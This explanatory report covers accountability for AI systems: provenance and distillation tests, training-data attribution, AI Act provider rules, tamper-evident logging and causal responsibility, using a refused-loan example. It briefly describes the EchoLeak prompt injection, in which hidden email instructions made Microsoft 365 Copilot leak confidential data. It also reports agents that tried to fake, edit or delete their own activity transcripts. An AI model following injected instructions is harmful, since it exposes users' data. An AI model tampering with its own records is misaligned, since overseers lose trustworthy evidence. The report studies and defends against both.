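If the suspect model is available only as an online service, the investigator has to work from its answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that gives the suspect and the possible parent the same random openings and counts how often both produce the same next word or word fragment. The test also compares the suspect in this way with a set of control models that are not its ancestors. The investigator concludes that the suspect descends from the possible parent only if it matches that model significantly more often than it matches any control.

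On over 600 models, with 3,000 prompts each, 90 to 95 per cent of the parents the test identified were correct, and it detected 80 to 90 per cent of the true relationships. Its accuracy depended heavily on the controls. With only four randomly chosen controls for a varied collection of models, fewer than 10 per cent of its positive findings were correct. Using more prompts did not fix these errors, because it made the test more sensitive to faint resemblances, some of which had nothing to do with descent. Nikolić and colleagues also assumed that nobody was trying to evade the test.

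Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, object to relying on similar outputs at all, because they found independent models with similar training data can resemble each other more than a model resembles its own descendant. They use the order of the training data instead. Models tend to retain later examples better than earlier ones, and developers normally shuffle their data randomly. If a suspect model predicts the later examples in one developer's shuffled list better than the earlier ones, it was very probably derived from that developer's model. An independent model could show this pattern only by chance, so the test gives an exact probability of a false alarm. That probability was about one in 100 million or lower for all but six of the more than 40 fine-tuned models tested.

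That guarantee depends on a record of the order in which the developer used its training data. A dishonest developer could invent an order afterwards to fit the suspect's behaviour, which would make the probability meaningless. The obvious safeguard is to sign and date a hash of the order at the time of training.

### Detecting distillation

Comparing weights can't detect distillation, because the student model never had the teacher's weights. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how much better the suspected student predicts text from each candidate teacher than an earlier version of the student does. The teacher whose text shows the largest improvement is the likely source.

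In the main test, the method picked the right teacher from ten candidates for all seven real models whose makers had openly used DeepSeek-R1. Deciding whether any distillation took place is harder. Accuracy was 92.9 per cent when Rawat and colleagues set the threshold using other students of the same teacher. In separate experiments with a teacher that was new to the test, it fell to 60.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The test also wrongly identified a substitute teacher as the source for 5 of 19 students. When the researchers used only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, without its written reasoning, the method never identified it as the teacher. The method may therefore be least useful for the companies most worried about copying, since many commercial services hide their models' reasoning.

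A developer can prepare for this by adding a mark to a model before release. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) describes a fingerprint tied to one subject area, mathematics problems. When only 50 of a student's 1,000 training examples came from that area, the fingerprint still appeared in 57 of 100 test answers, and in none of 100 answers on other subjects. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tests a statistical watermark, a slight preference for certain words. The method detected about 80 per cent of the texts written by students of a marked model, and wrongly flagged about 1.4 per cent of those written by students of an unmarked one. Neither method helps with models already in circulation without a mark.

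### Which training examples mattered?

Even a complete record of the tool's lineage would not show which bank statements in the training data led it to drop freelance income. Researchers use training-data attribution to try to trace an output to particular training examples. They estimate how the output would change if the developer removed one example and trained the model again.

With 40,000 statements, a direct answer for each would take 40,000 further training runs. The usual shortcut is the influence function, a technique from statistics that Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied to machine learning in 2017. Let $\hat\theta$ be the trained parameters, $\ell_j$ the loss on example $j$, and $m(\theta)$ the output of interest, such as the probability that the summary mentions freelance income. Removing example $j$ from $n$ examples changes the output by approximately

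$$m(\hat\theta_{-j}) - m(\hat\theta) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla m(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_j(\hat\theta)$$

Here $\nabla \ell_j$ measures how much the loss on the example changes as each parameter changes. $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, measures how sharply that loss curves over all the data as the parameters change. $\nabla m$ measures how the output changes as the parameters change.

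For example, a model with a single parameter might predict the same monthly income for everyone. If its developer trains it on 100 people to minimise squared error, it will predict their average, say 2,000 euros. If one of them earns 5,000 euros, the formula estimates that removing that person would lower the prediction by $(5{,}000 - 2{,}000)/100 = 30$ euros, while the true change is 30.30 euros.

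The formula suits large neural networks much less well. It assumes that training settled at a single best set of parameters, but developers often stop earlier, and a different random order of examples can lead to a different model. $H$ is also far too large to compute, so researchers approximate it. They check the estimates by removing random groups of examples, retraining, and correlating the predicted outputs with the real ones. Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom reported in *MAGIC* (2025) that existing methods' estimates often correlate only weakly with the results of retraining. Their method tracks each example's effect through every step of training, and its predictions correlated almost perfectly with those results for an image classifier and for fine-tuned language models.

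Achieving that accuracy requires the exact data order and random settings of the original run, and a computationally intensive calculation for each output under investigation. The software company could plausibly do this for its fine-tuning run if it kept those records. It looks impractical for the model company's original training run, and Reuel and colleagues still list attributing a model's behaviour to its data as an open problem.

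Attribution is also less useful in the applicant's case because it ranks the examples that a developer used, and the most likely fault is that the developer used too few statements like hers. A datasheet that gave the share of freelancers in the data would show this more directly and take almost no effort to produce.

### When a customer becomes the provider

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a record of who changed what can determine who has the provider's duties. Once a bank takes over as the provider of a system, the original company is no longer that system's provider. The table shows evidence that could prove the bank had taken over.

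| What the bank does | Evidence of the change | What remains to be judged |
|---|---|---|
| Puts its own name on the credit tool | The supplier's signed release, next to the bank's branded version and the sales contract | Whether the contract assigns the duties differently |
| Retrains the scoring model on its own customers | Hashes from before and after, the bill of materials, the training record and the supplier's original compliance assessment | Whether the modification was "substantial" |
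| Uses a general chatbot to screen loans | The chatbot's instructions for use, the bank's written prompts and its lending procedure | What purpose the chatbot's provider intended |

Retraining is the hardest contribution to classify. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Different hashes prove that the model changed but not how much, because even a harmless correction to one number changes the hash. The useful evidence is a signed copy of the original model, a list of the changes its provider had planned for, and results from the same accuracy tests on both versions.

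In the chatbot case, the bank could become the provider of a high-risk system without changing the model. The hashes would match and lineage tests would correctly identify it as the same model, so only records of what the bank used the chatbot for could prove that the bank had become the provider.

The rule for general-purpose models is more mechanical. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies such a model becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. A company can easily measure its own computation, but Wan and colleagues found that training computation is among the facts developers are least willing to publish. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it can use a third of a fixed threshold instead.

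## What should a running system record, and who can trust the record?

Signed files can prove which version of the credit tool the bank installed, but it takes a log to show what the tool did with one applicant's bank statements on a particular morning. A log is an automatic, time-ordered record of what a running system received, did and produced. Article 12 of the AI Act doesn't specify most of what a log must contain, and the two standards that should supply the missing detail were still awaiting approval in late September 2026, as Zhao noted in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026). For now, companies have to decide for themselves what to record. They also write the records that others may later use against them, so outsiders need a way to check that nobody has changed, invented or left out an entry.

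### Which causes a log should help to separate

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) starts from the causes an investigator might want to test. Agents are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps using tools such as a browser or a database. The paper's approach comes from aviation, where investigators look for causes at every level from company policy to a pilot's slip. The three kinds of cause it distinguishes also fit the credit tool well, although the tool is simpler than most agents.

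| Kind of cause | What it covers | Possible example in the loan case | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training and feedback data, training methods, standing instructions, the code around the model | The standing instructions mention only "regular" income | The instructions, logs from the surrounding code, documentation, records of changes |
| Contextual factors | The task, tools and information in this particular case | One page of a statement is a bad scan | The user's request, the documents supplied, tool versions and tool errors |
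| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | The model takes freelance payments for transfers from savings | The model's output and written reasoning, and a rerun under the same conditions |

Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive error" to mean a visible fault in what the system did, without assuming that a model thinks as a person does.

EchoLeak, a 2025 security flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, meant that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant leak confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it, but the public advisories don't show whether the model treated the hidden text as the user's request by mistake, or identified it as malicious and followed it anyway. According to Ezell and colleagues, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs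 and the model's written reasoning to find out.

Researchers disagree about whether to keep that written reasoning. Ezell and colleagues want developers to retain it, although they acknowledge that it doesn't always match how the model reached its answer. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) leave it out of the recorder they describe in *Agent Flight Recorder*, objecting that reasoning text varies between models, raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and may fall under contracts that forbid logging it. Their recorder stores eight things about each action: what the model proposed, which rules the system checked, who approved it, what ran, what changed, which sources the agent used, which software versions were running, and who delegated the task. This list suits a dispute about what an agent did, but the applicant's complaint is about something missing from a summary.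 In that case, the reasoning might give an investigator the first clue.

Some causes lie outside the log. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, and the company suspected a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial. No record of conversations would reveal such a combination, so Ezell and colleagues also want developers to keep a list of changes for every model version. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, add organisational records of who approved a change, which safeguards the company had documented, and who was supposed to escalate a problem. They also cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. A bank therefore needs a way to connect a customer's complaint to the right log entries.

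Ezell and colleagues propose a framework but don't test it, so we don't yet know whether investigators who follow it find causes more reliably.

### A log of the refused loan

The bank's combined log for the applicant might look like this, with the hash shortened:

```text
1  10:02:11  bank portal        application 1041 received with 3 statements (hash 7c1e...)
2  10:02:12  credit tool 3.1    statements sent to summariser 2.3 with the instruction
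                                "Summarise regular income and debts"
3  10:02:19  summariser 2.3     output: "Salary 1,450 euros a month. Debts 310 euros a month."
4  10:02:19  scoring model 1.8  income 1,450; debts 310; risk of default 0.23
5  10:02:20  credit tool 3.1    cut-off 0.15 (set by bank on 3 March); refusal recommended
6  10:41:03  officer screen     case opened by officer 27
7  10:41:21  officer screen     refusal confirmed by officer 27
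8  10:41:22  bank portal        refusal sent to applicant
```

An investigator who also has the statements can locate the error quickly. The hash confirms that these are the statements the applicant sent. They include her freelance income, but the summary in entry 3 omits it, so the scoring model used half her real income. The log also records the versions of all three components and the date the bank set the cut-off. It shows that the officer confirmed the refusal 18 seconds after opening the case.

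Entry 2 suggests that the software company's instruction to summarise "regular" income might have led the model to leave out payments that arrive irregularly. The investigator can't confirm this from the log alone, because that would mean running the same model version on the same statements with a different instruction, which requires access to the model. The log also doesn't contain the risk score she would have received with her full income.

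Other questions need other records. Only the software company's test reports could show whether the company had tried the tool on freelancers. To find out whether the bank wrongly refused other freelancers, someone would need many logs and a way to tell which applicants were freelancers. Unless the software logs every opening, the officer could have opened the statements even if the log has no entry for it.

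A real log would probably be split among several companies. The model company might hold the summariser's inputs and outputs, the software company the scoring model's records, and the bank the records of the officer's screen. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) makes the same point about multi-agent systems, where no single log captures the complete decision. The companies can join their logs if every entry carries a shared identifier, such as the application number, and their clocks are synchronised.

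The format of the record matters too. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in simulated agent logs and then searched for them. A text search for safety checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search over labelled fields returned just the relevant one. However, they compared their recorder with plain text files, and a bank's existing logging software would probably do better than plain text.

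### When a full log supports no legal finding

A bank could record all eight entries, satisfy Article 12, and still be unable to show that anyone could have stopped the refusal. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, calls the missing quality evidentiary adequacy. The argument covers yes-or-no findings about particular events, such as whether protected data left the organisation or whether a person could intervene. For such a finding, a record needs two kinds of information:

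- **Type:** which legal category each event belongs to, for example whether a file contained protected data.
- **Relation:** how the events are connected, for example whether one message drew on another, or whether someone's authority was still valid when they used it.

Entry 7 records that officer 27 confirmed the refusal, but the entry would look the same if the officer had no power to overrule the tool, or if the bank's software offered only a "confirm" button. To support a finding that human oversight was possible, the log would also have to record that the bank had assigned this officer as an overseer, that the officer's authority to override was valid at 10:41, and that the refusal took effect only after the officer's decision.

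Janssen's other main example involves two agents at one firm. One reads confidential files about a deal, and the other sends messages to the firm's traders. The rules allow both actions. The firm has broken the rules only if information from the files reached the traders, and a list of permitted actions can't show whether it did. Someone has to record which sources each message drew on.

Janssen concludes that a bare log may meet the logging duty in Article 12 without helping to show that the oversight duty in Article 14 was met. This is persuasive but close to true by definition, since nobody can derive a fact from a record that lacks it. An inspector can also check other sources, such as the bank's staff records, which might show the officer's authority, and the tool's manual, which might describe the override button. The criterion is therefore best applied to all the evidence together.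 It is also only a minimum, because a record with all the right fields can still be false.

It is still unknown whether existing logs fall short in practice. Janssen has designed an experiment in which three panels of experts would answer the same legal questions, the first from a bare log, the second from a log with relations, and the third from a log with relations and legal types. If the first panel did as well as the third, the criterion would be false or trivial. As of July 2026, nobody had run the experiment. The criterion excludes patterns across many decisions, so it doesn't cover whether the tool discriminates against freelancers.

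### How people respond to record-keeping

Logging can change the work it records. The title of *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) refers to the way organisations reorganise their activities so that they can record them for accountability, and to the side effects of doing so. The paper builds on Philip Agre's 1993 idea that to track work by computer, an organisation must first divide it into units a computer can register, and that people then adjust their work to fit those units.

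Some employers track office attendance by logging entry-card swipes, and some workers responded by swiping in and leaving soon after. Amazon then began to require at least two hours per visit. Similarly, if the bank logs whether officers open the statements, they will probably open more of them but not necessarily read more.

Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. They recruited 400 people with software experience through the online platform Prolific, asked about their work, and invited those who reported experience with such systems until they had 100 participants, from 21 countries. Their main findings were:

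| Finding | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Organisation automatically records information about its system | 87% |
| Record-keeping changed the organisation | 58% |
| Records serve to monitor or improve staff performance | 47% |
| Employees tried to resist or evade record-keeping | 23% |
| Employees changed their behaviour after record-keeping began | 22% |
| Organisation must record things it would prefer not to | 16% |

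Of the 58 respondents who saw a change in their organisation, 50 called it positive. Some said colleagues were more careful and took documentation more seriously, while others said colleagues were depressed or less focused. One respondent had seen people change information in bulk to meet their performance targets, then change it back after the audit.

These figures come from a small online sample and rest on what respondents believed about their colleagues. Nobody compared the records with what employees had done. The figures make it plausible that evasion is a regular problem, but they don't show how common it is. For the bank, the finding about staff performance may matter most. A log meant to show whether officers can oversee the tool also shows how fast each officer works. If managers use it to reward speed, officers will have even less reason to open the statements.

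### Privacy and retention

The eight entries contain information about an applicant's finances and an officer's working habits, and the statements contain much more. Data protection law conflicts with the investigator's wish to keep everything. Chappidi and colleagues summarise its usual principles as recording only what a purpose requires, using it only for that purpose, and keeping it only as long as necessary.

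*Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) summarises Article 19 of the AI Act, which requires providers, like deployers, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Banks must keep these logs as part of the documentation that financial law requires. Under Article 21, authorities can ask the provider for access to the logs.

Companies that sell access to language models may keep much less. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements to store nothing by default. The six-month rule applies to the software company as the tool's provider. If that company relied on the model company's copy of the summariser's inputs and outputs, the copy could be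 deleted before the applicant's complaint to the bank was over.

Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies keep logs for a default period, extend it when an investigation begins, and set a longer period from the start for sensitive uses such as helping people with financial decisions. An incident report could contain a redacted log, while the company keeps the full one for investigators who ask. Longer storage seems sensible for the credit tool, since a refused applicant may not suspect an error for months.

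Deleting data can also hide harm. Chappidi and colleagues mention a British police force's face recognition system. Images of people the system didn't recognise were deleted to protect privacy, which hindered an assessment of the system's fairness. Similarly, a bank that deletes applicants' occupations soon after each decision protects their privacy, but it can't later check whether it refuses freelancers too often.

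### Linking the entries with hashes

Suppose the software company deletes the word "regular" from entry 2 after the complaint. Nobody could tell from an ordinary log file. A hash chain makes such a change detectable by computing each entry's hash from both the entry's text and the previous entry's hash.

Let $e_i$ be the text of entry $i$, and let $H$ be a hash function such as SHA-256, whose codes are 32 bytes long. The symbol $\|$ means joining pieces of data end to end. Starting from an agreed value $c_0$, the logging software computes

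$$c_i = H(c_{i-1} \,\|\, i \,\|\, e_i)$$

and stores $c_i$ with the entry. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling what agents may do, builds its log this way. To check the log, a verifier recomputes every hash from the beginning.

After the deletion, the recomputed $c_2$ no longer matches the stored one. The company could replace the stored $c_2$, but the stored $c_3$ depends on the old $c_2$, so the mismatch would move to entry 3. To remove the mismatch, the company has to replace every hash from $c_2$ to $c_8$. Anyone who controls the log can do this with a computer in a fraction of a second.

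A bare chain therefore reveals accidental changes and tampering by people with limited access, but not a rewrite by the log's owner. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a safety screen for genetic designs made by AI agents, reports this weakness in its own log and also notes that someone can cut off the end undetected. The first five entries of a valid eight-entry chain also form a valid chain, so a log cut off before the officer's actions would pass the check. Giving an independent party the latest hash and the number of entries remedies both weaknesses.

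A secret key makes the chain harder to forge, because nobody can compute a valid hash without it. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports that the check caught all 500 attempts to tamper with keyed chains of ten entries, including edits, deletions, swaps and forged hashes. But the simulated attacker didn't have the key. If the software company keeps both the log and the key, the method doesn't protect the applicant from the company.

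### Proving one entry without showing the rest

Checking a chain from the start means reading the whole log, which is slow for a million entries and reveals other customers' data. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids both problems. With the eight entries above, the software builds it from the bottom up:

1. It hashes each entry, which gives $a_1$ to $a_8$.
2. It hashes these in pairs, so that $a_{12} = H(a_1 \| a_2)$, $a_{34} = H(a_3 \| a_4)$ and so on, which leaves four hashes.
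3. It hashes those in pairs, which leaves $a_{1234}$ and $a_{5678}$.
4. It hashes the last two together, which gives a single code, the root.

Suppose the bank wants to prove that entry 3, the faulty summary, belongs to the log with this root. It gives the verifier the entry and the hashes $a_4$, $a_{12}$ and $a_{5678}$. The verifier hashes the entry to get $a_3$, combines it with $a_4$ to get $a_{34}$, then combines that with $a_{12}$ and the result with $a_{5678}$. If the final hash equals the root, the entry was in the log in exactly that form, and the verifier has confirmed this without seeing the other seven entries.

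Each extra level doubles the number of entries but adds only one hash to the proof. Since $2^{20}$ is 1,048,576, a log of a million entries needs a proof of about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

### Publishing the root

A proof can be trusted only if the root it leads to can be trusted. If the software company signs the root with its private key, it can't later deny having issued that root. But the company could sign two roots, one for the original log and one for a version without the word "regular", and show each to a different person. So someone outside the company has to hold the root from the time the company computed it. Handing over or publishing the root is called anchoring.

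Bindschaedler and colleagues tested these layers on simulated agent logs of 10,000 entries. They tampered with each log at ten positions and recorded how often a check detected the tampering.

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | With published roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
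| Keeping a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain did not detect changes to the final entry, because no later hash depended on it. The simulated edits also left the later hashes unchanged, whereas a careful owner of the log would recompute them all. Doing so creates a second version of the log, which only the published roots exposed. These results follow from the mathematics, so the test mainly confirms that the code works.

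The recorder uses little time and storage. It takes about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log, so it adds about 28 microseconds and 240 bytes. Bindschaedler and colleagues report the totals as the added amounts. About one event in a hundred took roughly 30 milliseconds because the recorder was sealing a batch. These delays are negligible next to the seven seconds the summariser needed in the sample log.

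They publish their roots on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Under assumed prices, they projected that doing this for 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost \$2.30 on a cheap network linked to Ethereum and \$6,885 on Ethereum itself. At one event per second, a batch takes 100 seconds to fill, and until then an intruder could rewrite its entries without detection.

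A blockchain is useful mainly when two parties in a dispute never agreed on a witness. If they did agree on one, Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a timestamping service or a shared public log may be cheaper. The bank and the software company have a contract, so they could name a third party in it and send that party a 32-byte root every few minutes.

An AI agent may tamper with the log of its own activity, as may the log's owner. In *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, Brömme (2026) cites an independent investigation of a 2026 incident involving OpenAI's models, in which agents tried to fake, edit or delete parts of their own activity transcripts. Brömme argues that evidence about agents shouldn't depend only on records inside an environment the agents can influence. To limit cost and exposure of private data, Brömme suggests anchoring important events, such as approvals and data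 transfers, individually and routine messages in batches.

### Erasing personal data from a sealed log

A log that reveals every deletion can still meet the duty to erase personal data, usually by keeping the data outside the chain. The software encrypts the statements and the summary, stores them separately, and puts only their hashes and the decision into the chained entry. When the retention period ends, the bank destroys the encrypted data or the key. The chain still passes the check, because the check needs only the entries, not the encrypted files. *aiAuthZ* works this way and adds a new entry to record each erasure.

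Separate keys also allow partial disclosure. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, the operator derives a different key for every event, so it can give an auditor the keys to three events out of 1,000 without opening the rest. This protects the other events only if the operator cooperates willingly, because a court that obtains the key for a whole batch can open everything in it.

The hashes can leak information. Someone who has the hash of a monthly income could hash every plausible income until one matched. The software can prevent this by adding a long random number to the data before hashing and destroying that number along with the data. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that whether such erasure satisfies European data protection law depends on how easily the remaining details can be linked to a person.

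### False and missing entries

Hashes, signatures and published roots protect an entry once it is written, but they can't show that the entry was true or that the software recorded everything. If the credit tool had written "Summarise all income and debts" in entry 2 while sending a different instruction to the model, every check described so far would still succeed.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with coding agents. A harness is the software that passes messages between an agent's model and its tools, and it usually writes the log too. Dai and colleagues gave one harness a hash chain and made it write false logs. The harness left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The hash chain passed the check in all 28 runs.

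None of the 16 harnesses and similar frameworks examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Logs could also be incomplete without any tampering. When a model sent several commands at once, the widely used harness SWE-agent refused them and recorded neither the commands nor its refusal. In one set of 28 runs, this or a similar fault caused 19 of its logs to omit commands the model had sent, though nothing in those logs looked wrong.

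Careful reading doesn't reliably detect altered logs. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 logs and asked AI models and people to tell the altered logs from untouched ones. The model that best distinguished the two flagged 49 per cent of the altered logs and 5 per cent of the untouched ones. Another model flagged 85 per cent of the altered logs, but also 42 per cent of the untouched ones. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37 per cent of the altered logs and 10 per cent of the untouched ones.

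Zhao gives a short proof that no check of a log alone can show that the log is complete. Suppose a bank claims that an officer reviewed every refusal in March, and its log lists 1,000 refusals, all with a review. In one possible history, those were all the refusals. In another, there was one more, which nobody reviewed and the bank left out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, including its hashes and signatures, so any rule that accepts the claim based on this log would also accept it in the second history, where it is false.

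### A second record

It helps to compare a system's log with a record that someone else writes. In Zhao's teaching example, a firm's agent has a signed, chained log that lists three emails and passes every check, but the firm's mail server, run by a different team, recorded four. Comparing the two records reveals the gap but does not yet explain it, because a person might have sent the fourth email from the same account. The idea is older than AI agents. *AUDITA* (2026), which uses such records to calculate shares of blame, traces it to networks in which computers sign their messages and check one another's logs.

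Dai and colleagues used a separate program to record everything that passed between their coding agents' harness and the model, every process the harness started, and every file it changed. Software then compared this record with the harness's own log. Anything that appeared only in the separate record had been omitted from the log, and anything that appeared only in the log had been invented or changed.

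Dai and colleagues finalized the comparison rules before producing any of the logs for the main test. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. In an earlier round, it had flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs, mostly for one harmless kind of entry, so the researchers added exceptions. An AI attacker that knew the rules also found that the comparison accepted genuine sentences copied to a second place in the log. After a one-line repair, the attacker failed in all 50 attempts.

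The comparison also worked when the model itself received false results. Dai and colleagues made a harness report failed software tests as passed, both to the model and in the recorded messages. The separate record of processes still contained the tests' failure codes, which revealed the false report in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

The detection rates come from short coding tasks in a controlled environment, with five harnesses, so they may not carry over to a bank. The same arrangement would work there, though, because the bank could route all traffic between the credit tool and the language model through its own server and log it there. The instruction with the word "regular" would then exist in a record that the software company couldn't change. The model company might hold a third copy. For 708 calls to one model, Dai and colleagues obtained the model company's stored copies,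 and all of them matched the outside record exactly. There would be no third copy if the bank's contract requires the model company to store nothing.

Comparing two records would also test the record-keeping duty in a way that a system can fail. Buscemi and colleagues' scheme doesn't include such a test. Zhao recommends settling the details before anyone looks at the evidence. The bank should state which policy its claim refers to, which decisions and dates it covers, which records would settle it and who writes them, and what result would count against it. For the claim about reviews, the bank could compare the tool's log with the refusal letters its mail system sent in March. One letter without a review would disprove the claim if the record of reviews was complete. To support the claim, the bank would have to match every letter to a review and show that no refusal could go out any other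 way.

Numbering events can help reveal missing entries. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for logging multi-agent systems, places an independent recorder at each point where an agent calls a model, uses a tool or sends a message, and numbers the events at each point separately. A deleted event leaves a gap in the numbers. This method works only at points that have a recorder. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the recording software on protected hardware that can prove which program it is running, which would make the recorder harder to bypass, but they haven't built this.

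Some of what matters at the bank never passes through a computer. For example, the log would be the same whether an officer read the applicant's statements on paper or never looked at them.

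## Can a failure be traced to the part or party that caused it?

The log of the refused loan shows that the summary left out the applicant's freelance income, but not whether that error caused the refusal. Everyday reasoning and much of the law usually check this with the but-for test, under which an act caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. If the bank would have approved the loan given a complete summary, the faulty summary was a cause. The test works well when only one thing has gone wrong.

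### Two faults that each suffice

Suppose an investigator finds a second fault. The bank's lending rules set the cut-off at a risk of 0.20, but an employee entered 0.15 by mistake on 3 March. The investigator reruns the scoring model with the applicant's full income, and the estimated risk falls from 0.23 to 0.18.

| What the investigator changes | Risk | Cut-off | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.23 | 0.15 | Refused |
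| The summary | 0.18 | 0.15 | Refused |
| The cut-off | 0.23 | 0.20 | Refused |
| The summary and the cut-off | 0.18 | 0.20 | Approved |
| Only the officer's decision, to an override | 0.23 | 0.15 | Approved |

The bank would still have refused her if only one of the faults had been corrected. Under the but-for test, neither fault caused the refusal, and the only cause left is the officer's failure to override. Each company can defend itself by pointing to the other's mistake.

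The standard example of this problem has two arsonists, each of whom would have started the fire without the other. *Causes and Explanations in the Structural-Model Approach* (2013) counts each arsonist's act as an actual cause, as most people would. It uses Halpern and Pearl's definition from *Causes and Explanations*, which keeps the but-for test and lets the investigator apply it in circumstances slightly different from the real ones.

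The investigator first writes down a model, which consists of variables and equations for how they depend on each other. In the loan case, let $S=1$ if the summary omits the income, $C=1$ if the cut-off is wrong and $O=1$ if the officer overrides the tool. The refusal $R$ is then

$$R = (S \lor C) \land \lnot O$$

which means that the bank refuses the loan if at least one fault is present and the officer doesn't override. Roughly, an act is an actual cause if it and the outcome both happened, and the outcome depends on the act once the investigator makes some permitted change to the other variables. With the cut-off corrected, the refusal depends on the summary, so the faulty summary is a cause. With the summary corrected, it depends on the cut-off, so the wrong cut-off is a cause too.

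The definition needs rules about which changes to permit, because with enough changes almost anything could become decisive. Halpern's later version, in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), lets the investigator hold other facts fixed only as they actually were. Suppose the cut-off had been right, but a faulty nightly check would have refused the applicant that evening if the bank hadn't already refused her in the morning. By the but-for test, the summary made no difference. If the investigator holds fixed the fact that the check never ran on her file, a complete summary would have got her the loan, so the summary is a cause and the check is not. In the case of the two faults, this version treats each fault as part of one joint cause.

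Halpern knows of no convincing argument that any such definition is the right one, and thinks the best anyone can do is show that a definition is useful.

### Degrees of responsibility

In the loan case, this leaves three causes and no way to compare them. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, make responsibility a matter of degree. If an act is a cause, its degree of responsibility is

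$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before the act becomes decisive. An act that is not a cause scores 0.

If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any given voter's switch could change the result, so $k=5$ and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the vote is 6–5, each of the six winning voters is already decisive and has a degree of 1. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) also gives the example of a 1001–0 vote, in which each voter's degree would be 1/501.

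The same calculation for the loan gives:

| Conduct | Other changes needed first | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| The summary omits the freelance income | One: correct the cut-off | 1/2 |
| The bank enters the wrong cut-off | One: correct the summary | 1/2 |
| The officer confirms the refusal | None | 1 |

The degrees add up to 2, so they aren't shares, and a court couldn't use them directly to divide compensation. They also depend on how careless everyone else was, so a supplier's degree falls when it works with careless partners. For example, a third fault that was enough for a refusal on its own would lower the degree of each fault to 1/3, although nobody had behaved any better.

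The degrees of responsibility also depend on the causal model. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* gives an example in which one voter controls 1,000 votes, another controls one, and both back the winner. If the large voter must cast all 1,000 votes together, the small voter can never be decisive and scores 0. If the large voter may split them, an even split would make the single vote decisive, so the small voter scores 1/2, even though the actual vote is the same. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) argues that the equations can describe objective features of the world but that someone still has to choose the variables. In a dispute, the software company and the bank would have reason to propose different models.

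Another weakness is that too many things count as causes. The applicant's decision to apply is also a but-for cause of the refusal and would score 1. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concludes that causation must involve more than equations and adds a theory of what is normal, so that departures from the normal stand out. This helps with the applicant, because applying for a loan is normal. The theory is harder to use for the officer, because confirming a refusal in 18 seconds may be both usual for officers and against the rules.

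### Why the officer's 1 is not a verdict

The officer's degree of 1 means only that a change by the officer alone would have been enough to prevent the failure. It doesn't make the officer twice as much to blame as either company, because culpability also requires a breached duty. If the bank told its officers to open the statements and this one neglected to, the officer may be culpable. If the bank gave officers 20 seconds per case, or a screen without an override button, the officer had little real control, probably breached no duty, and may be the least culpable of the three despite having the highest degree.

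Chockler and Halpern's second measure, the degree of blame, accounts for what a person knew by averaging the degree of responsibility over the situations that person thought possible. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) illustrates it with ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet, though none knows who. The one who fires it has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

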